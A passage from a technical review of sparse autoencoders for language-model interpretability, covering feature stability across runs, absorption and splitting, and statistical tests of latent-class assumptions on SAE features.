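Agreement between runs matters partly because the usual quality scores don't reliably identify a good dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none but explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

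On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
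| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores cannot certify a dictionary, but they also do not prove that trained SAEs learn nothing, since a weak test can miss a real difference. Stability across seeds does detect a difference in at least one such comparison. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, while automated descriptions of the features could still score well.

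### How to run the check

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations with different random initializations. Vary the order of the data in some runs, because Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues kept it fixed and so measured only the effect of initialization. Five extra runs give a rough answer: a feature that reappears in all five could still have a true reappearance rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.
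2. Match the features of each pair of runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose feature A₁ has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with B₁ and B₂, and A₂ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.10. Pairing A₁ with its nearest neighbor leaves A₂ with 0.10. The algorithm pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for a total of 1.65 instead of 1.00.
3. Report the whole distribution of cosines, broken down by how often the features are active. Ignore signs only if the SAE allows negative strengths. In an ordinary TopK SAE, opposite directions are different features.
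4. Keep the same pairing and compare the codes on new inputs. Report the overlap of the active features and the difference in their strengths.
5. Repeat the comparison on a randomly initialized network, to see how much agreement the method produces without any learned structure.

The dog example shows why the codes should be reported separately. If p and r are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between r and p + r is 0.71. The dictionaries {p, r} and {p, p + r} then count as fully shared at the common threshold of 0.7, and their average cosine is 0.85. But on labrador texts, the first dictionary activates two features and the second activates one, so the overlap of their codes is 0.5.

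### Why agreement is necessary but not sufficient

A claim that the whole dictionary is unique requires agreement between runs, because two different dictionaries can't both be the only possible one. A claim about particular features can hold without full agreement. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true ones. The average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run used its surplus features differently. Runs can therefore share a core of correct features even when their overall agreement is low, and a researcher can look for that core by reporting how often each feature reappears.

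High agreement, however, can come from a bias that all the runs share. The SAE in Cui and colleagues' example would turn strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.5, 0.2 and 0 every time, so using more seeds would not reveal the error. Shared settings can have the same effect. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this partly explains an earlier study's success in matching features across its layers. In the extreme case, two teams could fix their decoders at the same random directions, as in one of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines. They would then report a dictionary similarity of exactly 1, even though they had chosen the directions before looking at the network.

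## Checking whether the dictionary has altered the hierarchy

Sparsity is one source of bias that all training runs share. It matters a great deal for drawing a tree over features, because sparse training discourages pairs such as "dog" and "labrador", where one concept is a special case of the other.

### Splitting and absorption

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 text (binary data written as ordinary characters) in a small SAE. A larger SAE had three features in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. This is called feature splitting, and it is often harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". Combining the two gives "starts with L".

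Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", which activated a feature for that specific word instead. They also had a "starts with S" direction that a linear classifier had learned from labeled words. The "short" feature's cosine with that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature normally is, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature normally does.

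The researchers then tested whether the model used this contribution. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. The first-letter information was therefore still in the network, and the SAE had just assigned it to a different feature.

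Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main feature is completely off and one other feature clearly dominates.

In the dog example from the background section, {p, q} needed fewer active features than {p, r} because q had fully absorbed the dog direction. A short proof by Chanin and colleagues covers partial absorption as well. Let the labrador feature take over a share δ of the dog direction, and reduce the dog feature's strength by δ on labrador texts. The reconstruction remains exact, and the average total strength is

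p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

where p₁₁ is the share of texts about labradors and p₁₀ the share about other dogs. Every increase in δ therefore lowers the total. The proof lets the labrador direction grow longer as it absorbs the dog direction. If all directions must have length 1, the saving is smaller, but absorption still pays. With 5% of texts about labradors and 15% about other dogs, the total falls from 0.25 to 0.221 instead of 0.20.

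### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) examines whether larger SAEs approach a unique, complete list of indivisible features. The paper compares eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from one SAE into another and measuring the reconstruction error. Some features from a larger SAE reduced the error of a smaller one because they carried information it lacked. Others increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

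Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, with two active on a blue square, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may contain something the parts miss.

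Dictionary size can therefore change the latent structure. If color and shape are independent, the six-feature dictionary suggests two unconnected hidden variables with three values each, while the nine-feature dictionary suggests one hidden variable with nine values.

### Why strict nesting is unstable

Dorrell derives a more general result from the training objective of ordinary dictionary learning, which minimizes the squared error plus 2λ times the total strength, with directions of length 1 and no negative strengths. At an optimum, no small change to the code can reduce this loss.

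Suppose we make a small change to a dictionary with separate dog and labrador features. Let θ be the angle between their directions, m the average strength of the labrador feature over all texts, and ε a small number.

1. On every text, lower the dog strength by ε times the labrador strength, and add ε times the dog direction to the labrador direction. To first order in ε, the reconstruction stays the same. The average dog strength falls by εm.
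2. The labrador direction is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ. Scaling it back to length 1 raises the average labrador strength by εm cos θ. The net saving is εm(1 − cos θ).
3. If the labrador feature is ever active while the dog feature is off, step 1 would make the dog strength negative. To prevent this, raise the dog strength on all texts by εM, where M is the greatest labrador strength on any text with dog off. The constant offset b can cancel the effect on the reconstruction, but the extra strength costs εM.

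The original pair can be optimal only if the cost is at least as large as the saving:

1 − cos θ ≤ M / m.

Every labrador is a dog, so M is zero and the condition holds only if cos θ = 1, meaning the two directions are identical. A feature that is active only when another is active therefore cannot be preserved at an optimum, whatever the angle between them. The full condition extends this result to many features at once.

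Absorption restores stability. If the dog feature is active only on dogs other than labradors, the labrador feature reaches 20 times its average strength while the dog feature is off, and the dog feature reaches 6.7 times its average while the labrador feature is off. The cosine between p and p + r is 0.71, so stability only requires both ratios to exceed 0.29. Splitting also restores stability, because features for separate breeds are never active together. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". Leaving labrador out of the dictionary does not help, because an optimal dog feature would then have to include part of the labrador direction.

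A larger dictionary leads to more splitting. Two perpendicular features with strength 1 each have a total strength of 2, but a single feature along their sum needs only 1.41 for the same reconstruction, so adding it lowers the loss. In the limit, every ray of data from the offset b gets its own feature, except for points within a distance λ of b, which need none. Real SAEs are much too small to reach this limit, but it means that increasing their size has no natural stopping point at which the hierarchy reappears.

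### What the test finds in GPT-2

Dorrell tested the condition on a public SAE with 24,576 features, trained on web text at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Among the 3,700 features active on more than 0.5% of about 65,000 tokens, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it. Including rarer features raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it. Tests on sets of up to 100 features also found no violations but covered only a small selection of sets.

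This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests. M is a maximum, so a single token where the child is on and the parent is off can be enough to pass. A feature with 400 activations could pass easily even if its parent were also active on 399 of them. The result rules out strict nesting among these features on these tokens, but it doesn't show how much near-nesting there is.

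Violations did appear when the same SAE processed unfamiliar data. There were 146 violating pairs with activations from layer 4 instead of layer 8, and 22 with activations from layer 6. French, German and code datasets also produced some. In every violating pair from the layer shifts, one feature was active only when the other was.

A graph drawn from these hierarchies would be misleading. On French text, a feature for foreign words was active so widely that a feature for "as" or "like" appeared nested inside it. On the original web text, the nested grammar features were almost always active without the foreign-word feature. In Python code, a feature for islands and beaches became a child of one for stray spaces. Researchers who apply a public SAE to a new kind of text should therefore also check each nested pair on the SAE's training data.

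Dorrell lists several limitations. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so features that meet it may still not be optimal. The theory covers ideal dictionary learning and leaves out the encoders that SAEs use. It also assumes a penalty on total strength. TopK SAEs instead limit the number of active features, though Chanin and colleagues found absorption in them too.

### The empty cell

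The consequences for latent trees are easiest to see in a two-by-two table. These are the counts per 100 texts if each feature matches its concept:

| | Labrador on | Labrador off |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on | 5 | 15 |
| Dog off | 0 | 80 |

After full absorption, they become:

| | Labrador on | Labrador off |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on | 0 | 15 |
| Dog off | 5 | 80 |

In a strict hierarchy, the cell for labrador without dog is empty. Absorption fills that cell and empties the one for labrador with dog. If the features are the latent variables, neither table meets the full-support assumption made by Lee and Gu and by Zhang and colleagues, which rules out empty cells. Their theorems therefore can't certify the arrow from dog to labrador in a strict hierarchy, and sparse training tends to remove that hierarchy before anyone can apply them.

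Merging dog and labrador into one variable with three values removes the empty cell, but it also removes the arrow between them, as in the example from Kivva and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to variables with ordered values. For a single three-valued variable, their formula requires at least five indicators.

If the features are instead indicators of a hidden topic, the original table causes no difficulty. Suppose barking is on in 60% of dog texts of any breed and 5% of other texts. A hidden "about dogs" class then explains all three features. The dog feature is on exactly when a text is in the class, and labrador and barking are independent within the class.

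After absorption, the data no longer fit this model. Among the 20 dog texts, the dog feature is on in 15 and the labrador feature in 5. If the two were independent within these texts, we would expect 3.75 texts with both, but there are none. The overall correlation between the two features changes from 0.46 to −0.10, while both remain positively correlated with barking. In any tree of on/off variables, the product of the three correlations among three features cannot be negative, because each edge's correlation appears in it twice. Here the product is negative, so no such tree can fit the altered data. An analyst who works only with the distances −ln|ρ| would miss this, because the absolute value discards the sign.

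A hidden variable with three values fits the altered data exactly, so the analyst could report a good fit, and with enough further indicators even a unique one. But the tree would describe mutual exclusion that the training objective created. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the on/off data, because two concepts that really are exclusive, such as dogs in 15 texts and tax forms in 5, would give the same table.

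To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs the directions and some labeled examples. The procedure of Chanin and colleagues can serve as a check:

1. Train a linear classifier for the parent concept on labeled texts.
2. Find texts where the classifier detects the concept but the parent feature is off.
3. On those texts, multiply each active feature's strength by its cosine with the classifier's direction. A small cosine alone is not reassuring, as the "short" feature shows.
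4. Switch off the leading candidate, with and without its component along the classifier's direction, and compare the effects on the model's output.

The last step needs a task that depends on the concept, and it works only in layers where the model still has to use the information at that token. Chanin and colleagues could not apply it to the first-letter task beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B.

If splitting has left only features for separate breeds, "dog" can be present only as a hidden variable above them. Lee and Gu note that in their general setting, nobody can recover a latent variable that has no observed children of its own, because summing over its values leaves the observed distribution unchanged. If the breeds are themselves latent variables, a tree model may still find "dog" above them, but only because the analyst assumed a tree.

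### Hierarchies with exceptions

Few hierarchies in language are strict. Labrador is also a region of Canada, so a feature for the word might be active in one text per 100 that has nothing to do with dogs:

| | Labrador on | Labrador off |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on | 4 | 16 |
| Dog off | 1 | 79 |

Every cell is now filled, which satisfies the full-support assumption. The pair also passes Dorrell's test if all strengths are equal, because the labrador feature reaches 20 times its average while dog is off. But if the labrador feature had a strength of only 0.02 on the text about Canada, it would reach only about 0.5 times its average while dog is off, and the pair would fail unless the cosine between the two directions was at least 0.5. An on/off table with no empty cells therefore does not guarantee that a hierarchy is stable.

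A pair that passes the check can still be distorted. In a simulation, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time. The parent feature's strength was 1.00 when its concept appeared alone but 0.67 when both appeared. The child feature's strength was 1.05 with the parent and 0.95 without it. The values 0.67, 1.05 and 0.95 are what one would expect if the child's direction had absorbed about a third of the parent's.

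As a rough calculation, suppose the labrador direction absorbs a small share δ of the dog direction. This lowers the loss by about 2λδ on each text about labrador dogs, but adds a squared error of about δ² on each text about the region, where the dog component is unwanted. With four texts of the first kind for each of the second, the total loss is lowest at δ ≈ 4λ, or 0.04 if λ is 0.01. In general, δ is roughly λ times the ratio of ordinary cases to exceptions, as long as the result is small. As exceptions become rarer, the distortion grows towards full absorption. For the penalty that Chanin and colleagues report, the formula gives a share much smaller than a third, so trained SAEs may absorb more than the ideal optimum requires.

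Partial absorption leaves the on/off table unchanged as long as the dog feature stays above zero, but it may fall to zero. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary in a strict hierarchy, the parent feature was weakly active on typical inputs with the child but off when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In a TopK SAE, a weakened feature is also more likely to fall outside the k largest activations and be set to zero. The observed table can therefore lie anywhere between the true one and the fully absorbed one, and any error in it will carry over to a model fitted to it. For a soft hierarchy, the parent's average strength with and without the child is worth reporting alongside the four counts.

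### Training the hierarchy in

Several newer designs are meant to protect broad features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains nested dictionaries. The smallest contains only the first features, and each larger one adds more, up to the full dictionary. Each must reconstruct the activation on its own.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the first dictionary contains only the dog feature, and p and r are perpendicular with length 1. On a labrador text, the first dictionary's squared error is 1 if the dog feature is on and 2 if it is off. Turning the feature off lowers the full dictionary's loss by at most 2λ × 0.59, so for a small λ it no longer lowers the total loss.

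The nested objective also shifts the dog feature's direction towards r, because that feature must reconstruct labrador texts as well as possible on its own. If the two reconstruction errors count equally and the dog strength stays at 1, the best dog direction in this example is about p + 0.14r. A Matryoshka SAE favors broad features early in the list, so the ordering from broad to specific is partly a product of the training. It does not specify which later feature belongs to which earlier one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

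*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead, by building matching pursuit into an SAE. The encoder selects the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left. If r is shorter than p, a labrador text first activates dog and then labrador, so the encoder can represent a hierarchy in steps. But if the dictionary contains p and p + r, the encoder selects p + r and stops. Whether matching pursuit recovers the right hierarchy therefore depends on the dictionary it learns.

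Tree-structured SAEs go furthest in imposing a hierarchy. In the design of Muchane and colleagues, each broad feature has its own small SAE, which runs only when the broad feature is active and keeps only one specific feature. A child can therefore never be active without its parent, and two children of the same parent can never be active together. The cells for these two combinations would be empty even if the activations were random noise, so finding them empty is no evidence of a hierarchy in the network.

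Such a design can still capture real structure, because the data influence which children end up under which parent. Muchane and colleagues report better reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B than with a standard SAE, which suggests that the constraint suits the activations. But a child feature need not be a kind of its parent. In one of their examples, the children of a "marriage" feature include "engagement" and "divorce".

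Common benchmarks don't show whether the links between parent and child features are correct. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures absorption and splitting on first-letter tasks, and composition by the similarity between feature directions. These scores can show that a parent feature has fewer gaps, but not that the SAE has attached each child to the correct parent. Shen and colleagues, whose method allows several parents, also distinguish recovering good features from recovering their structure. A more direct test is to train a classifier for the parent concept on labeled texts, without using the SAE, and check whether it detects the concept wherever the child is active. This test could come out negative, unlike a check for nesting in the SAE's output.

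## Testing the latent-class assumptions on neural activations

Even with a stable dictionary and a sound hierarchy, an analyst still must choose between the two role assignments from the background section. Either the coordinates of the activation vector are the indicators and the features are the latent variables, or the on/off features are the indicators of a few coarser latent variables, such as "this passage is about dogs". Some theorems for generative models instead use the text itself as the indicator. The assumptions fail in different places depending on which of the two assignments the analyst chooses.

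### Coordinates as indicators

Both the double triangular condition and the generic condition require at least 2K + 1 indicators for K latent variables. An SAE with 4,096 features would therefore need 8,193 indicators, but a layer of Pythia-160M has only 768 coordinates. The gap is similar in larger models. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) describes public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer, which would require 32,769 indicators, but the activations have only 2,304 entries. With 768 coordinates, there can be at most 383 on/off latent variables. Either condition can therefore hold only in a layer with fewer than half as many features as dimensions, where there would be no superposition to resolve.

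A coordinate is a real number, so it can carry more information than an on/off indicator. For example, if three features add 1, 2 and 4 to a coordinate when active, each of its eight possible values corresponds to a different combination of active features. But Lee and Gu state the same condition on the rows of the measurement graph for every type of indicator data, so this extra information does not reduce the number of rows required.

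The measurement graph is also too dense. A feature's direction has one entry per coordinate, and training leaves practically none of them at exactly zero, so nearly every entry in the graph is a one. No coordinate has exactly one parent, so there are no pure children and the search for a triangular block can't start. Every feature acts on the same set of coordinates, so the subset condition fails for every pair. Rounding small weights to zero would create gaps in the graph, but a typical entry of a unit vector in 768 dimensions is only about 0.036, so the choice of cut-off would largely determine the result.

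Zhang and colleagues can drop the subset condition if features combine additively. Lee and Gu's alternative, monotonicity, is less helpful here because it requires all the features that act on a coordinate to push it in the same direction, whereas decoder directions contain both positive and negative entries.

Another assumption is that every combination of latent values can occur. A TopK code with 40 of 4,096 features active allows about 10⁹⁶ of the 10¹²³³ combinations. The network itself need not have a fixed limit on how many features are active at once, but no dataset could show that all the remaining combinations are possible.

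### What on/off coding leaves unexplained

Local independence fails for a different reason. Suppose a feature has decoder weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on two coordinates, and its strength s varies with a variance of 1 among the inputs where it is on. The coordinates are

h₁ = 0.5s + e₁ and h₂ = 0.4s + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Among the inputs where the feature is on, the covariance of the two coordinates is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. If each noise term has a variance of 0.1, the correlation is 0.66. Local independence would require it to be zero. Knowing that the feature is on doesn't tell us how strong it is, and the strength moves both coordinates together.

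The dependence disappears if we hold the strength itself fixed. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for three Gaussian variables that are all dependent on one another. If the first and third are independent given the second, they are no longer independent given a version of the second that has been sorted into categories. SAE strengths contain many exact zeros and are not Gaussian, so the theorem does not cover them directly, but the mechanism is the same.

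An analyst who keeps the latent-class model can absorb the leftover covariance by adding classes for "weakly on" and "strongly on". Covariances alone would not reveal the mistake of treating a graded hidden variable as a set of classes. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* (2011) notes that models with graded hidden variables and models with hidden classes are well known to imply equivalent decompositions of the covariances.

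### Linearity and sparsity as another route to uniqueness

The features may still be unique despite these failures. Apart from the three-indicator rule and the subset condition, the graph conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The graph conditions also do not use the two properties SAEs rely on, that features add linearly and that few are active at once. The dictionary theorems from the earlier section on stability use both properties and allow many more features than dimensions.

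The two approaches have incompatible assumptions about feature strength. Local independence requires strength to be constant, but the diversity condition of Nelson and colleagues requires it to vary. A researcher therefore can't strengthen a certificate by combining the two sets of assumptions for the same features.

Besides the small reconstruction error that Nelson and colleagues need, the sparse route requires that features not occur together too often. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, the critical level for its measure of co-occurrence is 1/√n, where n is the number of features, or 1/64 for 4,096 features. In experiments on synthetic data, the SAE's learned directions clearly matched the true features only when co-occurrence was below this level. According to the paper, high co-occurrence is common when one concept is strongly correlated with another, as dog is with labrador. These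 theorems also identify only the features' directions and strengths, not how the features depend on one another.

### Features as indicators

If the features are the indicators, the number of indicators is no longer a problem. Ten hidden topics need at least 21 indicators, and 16,384 features would be enough for up to 8,191 topics. Pure children are also plausible, since many features probably respond to only one topic. The empty cells of a strict hierarchy matter only if the hidden topics themselves are nested.

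Local independence now means that features are independent of one another among passages on the same topic. Absorption can break this independence, as the previous section showed, and the rule that decides which features are on can break it too.

Suppose an SAE has three features and a TopK limit of one. The encoder's scores for the features are independent, no latent class affects them, and each feature has the highest score on a third of the inputs. After TopK, each feature is on with probability 1/3, and no two are ever on together, although two independent features would both be on for 1/9 of the inputs. The correlation between any two features is −0.5.

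A latent class model can fit these data, but only trivially, because its hidden class just identifies which feature is on. No two features are ever on together, so local independence allows at most one feature in each class to have a rate above zero. Every observation has a feature on, so that rate must be 1. The model therefore needs three classes, one for each feature.

The same thing happens with any limit k if exactly k features are on for every input. The number of active features is then constant, so its variance within each class is zero. Under local independence, this variance is the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over all features j, where pⱼ is feature j's rate in the class. The sum is zero only if every rate is 0 or 1. So a latent class model can hold exactly for a complete TopK code only if each class consists of a single on/off pattern.

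For a small group of features in a large dictionary, the effect may be much weaker. If TopK selected among 4,096 features at random, the correlation between any two would be −1/4,095. But competition is concentrated among features with scores near the cut-off, and it can create positive or negative correlations. Suppose k is 2 and features A and B score 1 on every text. On half of the texts, features C and D both score 2 and are selected instead. A and B are then active only on the other half, so their activations have a correlation of 1 although their scores never change. An analyst would conclude that A and B respond to the topic behind C and D.

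An analyst can remove this direct competition by choosing a suitable SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues distinguish designs that keep only the largest strengths, such as TopK and BatchTopK, from JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. With fixed thresholds, whether a feature is on depends only on its own score. BatchTopK selects the largest strengths across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features can vary by input, but an input's code depends on the other inputs in the batch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain in *Sparse but Wrong* that researchers convert such an SAE to a single fixed threshold after training. An analyst should use the converted version to produce the on/off table.

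Fixed thresholds do not undo any mixing of features that an SAE learned during training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on five synthetic features, of which two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. When the SAE was limited to an average of two active features, it learned all five correctly. With a limit of 1.8, it added part of the first feature's direction to the other four, even though training started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, it subtracted part of that direction instead.

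This mixing reduces the reconstruction error. In a larger experiment with 50 features, about 11 active at a time, an SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. If real SAEs do the same, several features will probably respond to a concept that none of them is supposed to represent, and their on/off values will be related for that reason alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. To find a better limit, they look for the one that minimizes the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions. In their synthetic experiments, the minimum was at the true number of active features.

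### On/off, graded or curved

The latent-class theorems also require variables that take only a few discrete values. Researchers have tested whether features meet this requirement by training SAEs whose feature strengths can only be 0 or 1.

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) did this for SAEs and for transcoders, which predict a layer component's output from its input. On average, binary features were easier to interpret than ordinary ones, but substituting them into the language model harmed its predictions more. The binary transcoders also learned features that were on for more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, while no feature of the ordinary transcoder was on for more than 10%. When the researchers weighted the interpretability scores by how often features were on, the ordinary versions scored slightly higher. They suggest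 that the information usually stored in low strengths had moved into the very frequent features.

An on/off table that counts any activation above zero as "on" can combine responses to very different contexts. In one of their examples, a feature of an ordinary transcoder responded to documentation inside Python code in the top seven tenths of its activation range, but to many unrelated contexts below that.

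*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more favorable result, with no significant difference in reconstruction loss between its binary design and the baselines. But a binary code can also reconstruct graded concepts well, so this result doesn't show that the underlying concepts are binary. For example, three on/off features with directions d, 2d and 4d can add up to any whole-number multiple of d from 0 to 7, which lets them represent eight strengths of a single concept.

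Language models represent some concepts as curved structures rather than single directions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved structures, which they call manifolds, for days, colors, temperatures and other concepts at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations along the curve from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

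Several other papers from 2026 describe similar geometry. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* finds manifolds for time and space in Llama 2 7B and argues that they are compatible with both linear representation and superposition. *The Shape of Beliefs* studies curved representations of a model's beliefs about a mean and a spread, where the best direction for reading a quantity rotates as the mean changes. *How to track your tangent space* proposes a "weak" linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points on nearly orthogonal manifolds, only some of which are straight rays. Under that hypothesis, the on/off feature is at best one case among several.

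An SAE can represent a manifold with a small group of features that spans the whole space containing it and is active at every point, or with features that each cover one region. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, with the geometry spread over more features than its dimension requires. In the representation of calendar years, for example, many features responded to the last digit, activating once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

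Tiling violates local independence. Suppose each day of the week has its own feature, and each text in the class "mentions a day" mentions exactly one day, with all seven equally common. Within the class, each feature is on in a seventh of the texts and no two are on together, so the correlation between any two is −1/6. The analyst needs seven classes, one per day, to explain these correlations, which again only renames the features.

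A model can also fit data from a circle well even though its latent variables don't exist. Suppose a concept can lie at any angle on a circle with equal probability, and a dictionary has four features that point east, west, north and south. On each input, either east or west is on, and either north or south is on. The on/off data then look like two independent binary variables. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees reconstructs the circle equally well but gives a different pair of independent binary variables. The on/off values don't show that both variables come from a single angle, but the strengths do, because the squares of the two active strengths always add up to the same number. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAE features change between training runs partly because a dictionary can cover a manifold in different ways.

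They also propose a way to find groups of features that cover one manifold. They fit an Ising model, which gives the on/off values sᵢ (coded as +1 and −1) the probability

P(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ).

The fields hᵢ account for how often each feature is on, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct relation between two features given all the others. Couplings are strongly negative between features that cover separate regions and positive between features that jointly span a manifold. On three known manifolds, these couplings and conditional co-activation grouped the features most clearly, while the cosines between directions failed to do so. Applied without labels to an SAE, the method recovered the known manifolds for temperature, color and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific contexts.

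Negative couplings can have several causes, including TopK competition and absorption. Recomputing the on/off values with fixed thresholds removes TopK competition, and the classifier test from the previous section can detect absorption. If neither explains the couplings, it's worth plotting the original activations for the concept to look for a curve.

### Testing a fitted model

The most direct test of a latent class model fitted to a group of features is whether pairs of features are still related once the model has accounted for the class. In the example from the background section, labrador is on in 250 of 1,000 passages and barking in 350, and the model predicts that both are on in 125. If both are instead on in 150, with the same totals for each feature, the usual chi-square statistic for the two-by-two table is about 14, so the class does not explain all of the association between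 them.

The analyst can't simply look up this value in a standard table, because the same data produced the model's predictions. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) solves the same problem for pass/fail scores on pairs of grading criteria. Adapted to features, its procedure works as follows:

1. For each pair of features, estimate the latent variable for each text from the other features only. Otherwise, the dependence between the two features would influence the estimate and partly hide itself.
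2. Subtract the rates that the model predicts from the observed values of the two features.
3. Compute the correlation between these residuals across texts.
4. Simulate many datasets from the fitted model, which satisfies local independence exactly, and repeat the whole analysis on each, including the fitting. Flag a real pair if its correlation is larger in absolute value than 95% of the simulated ones.

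The simulations matter because the statistic is biased in small samples, such as the 48 responses per prompt in that paper. Even if the model is correct, the procedure flags 5% of pairs, which would be about 101 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 features in the graph that Meherab and colleagues fitted. The analyst has to compare the number of flags with that baseline. Tokens from the same text are also related, so the analyst should sample one token per text or treat whole texts as the units.

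*AI Cartography* (2026) uses a test for benchmark questions that needs less computation. It estimates how much the fit would improve if the model allowed one additional covariance between two items, and it doesn't require refitting the model for each pair. If many pairs fail, the analyst can also model the remaining dependence. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a survey of statistical models for tests and questionnaires, describes models that combine latent traits with an Ising model for the dependence that the traits don't explain.

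Another approach is to compare the model with rivals on texts not used for fitting. Useful rivals include a model with more classes, one with a graded hidden variable, and one with a direct link between two features. In the labrador example, a model with the correct joint frequency would gain about 0.007 in average log-likelihood per passage, or about 7 over 1,000 held-out passages. This comparison can show that a model is worse than a specific alternative, but it can't distinguish models that imply the same distribution, such as two versions of a latent tree with different roots.

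The rank of a two-way table can be used to check the number of classes. *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* proves that, under its assumptions, the table for two indicators has a rank equal to the number of latent states. The indicators must have more possible values than the latent variable, which on/off features never do. The two-by-two table for a pair of on/off features has a rank of at most 2, so its rank shows only whether the two features are related.

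Keeping more levels of strength makes the test informative. Suppose a concept is equally often weak, medium or strong, and two features each show the correct level 80% of the time and each wrong level 10% of the time. The three-by-three table has singular values of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.16. With only two classes, the third would be zero. If the analyst merges medium and strong into "on", the table becomes two-by-two and has no third singular value to test. Combining features also helps, since two groups of three on/off features give an eight-by-eight table. Sampling noise makes every estimated table full rank, so the test must check whether the smallest singular values are larger than noise alone would produce.

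Rare features make these tests unreliable. If two unrelated features are each on in 1% of 10,000 texts, we expect both in only one text, and the usual approximations for chi-square tests are poor with such small counts. The test in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data* (Qing, 2026) uses all features at once. For N texts and J features, it divides each residual by its expected standard deviation and by √N, then computes the largest singular value of the resulting matrix. This value should be no larger than about 1 + √(J/N) if the number of classes is correct. The theory assumes that no rate is close to 0 or 1.

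A small example shows why that assumption matters. With 100,000 texts and 1,000 features, the limit is 1.1. Suppose two features are each on only once, in the same text, and the fitted model gives each a rate of 1 in 100,000. Those two activations alone make the largest singular value at least 1.41, so a single text can push it over the limit. An analyst should therefore set a minimum frequency for features before running the test. Qing's test also can't detect when a model has too many classes, only when it has too few.

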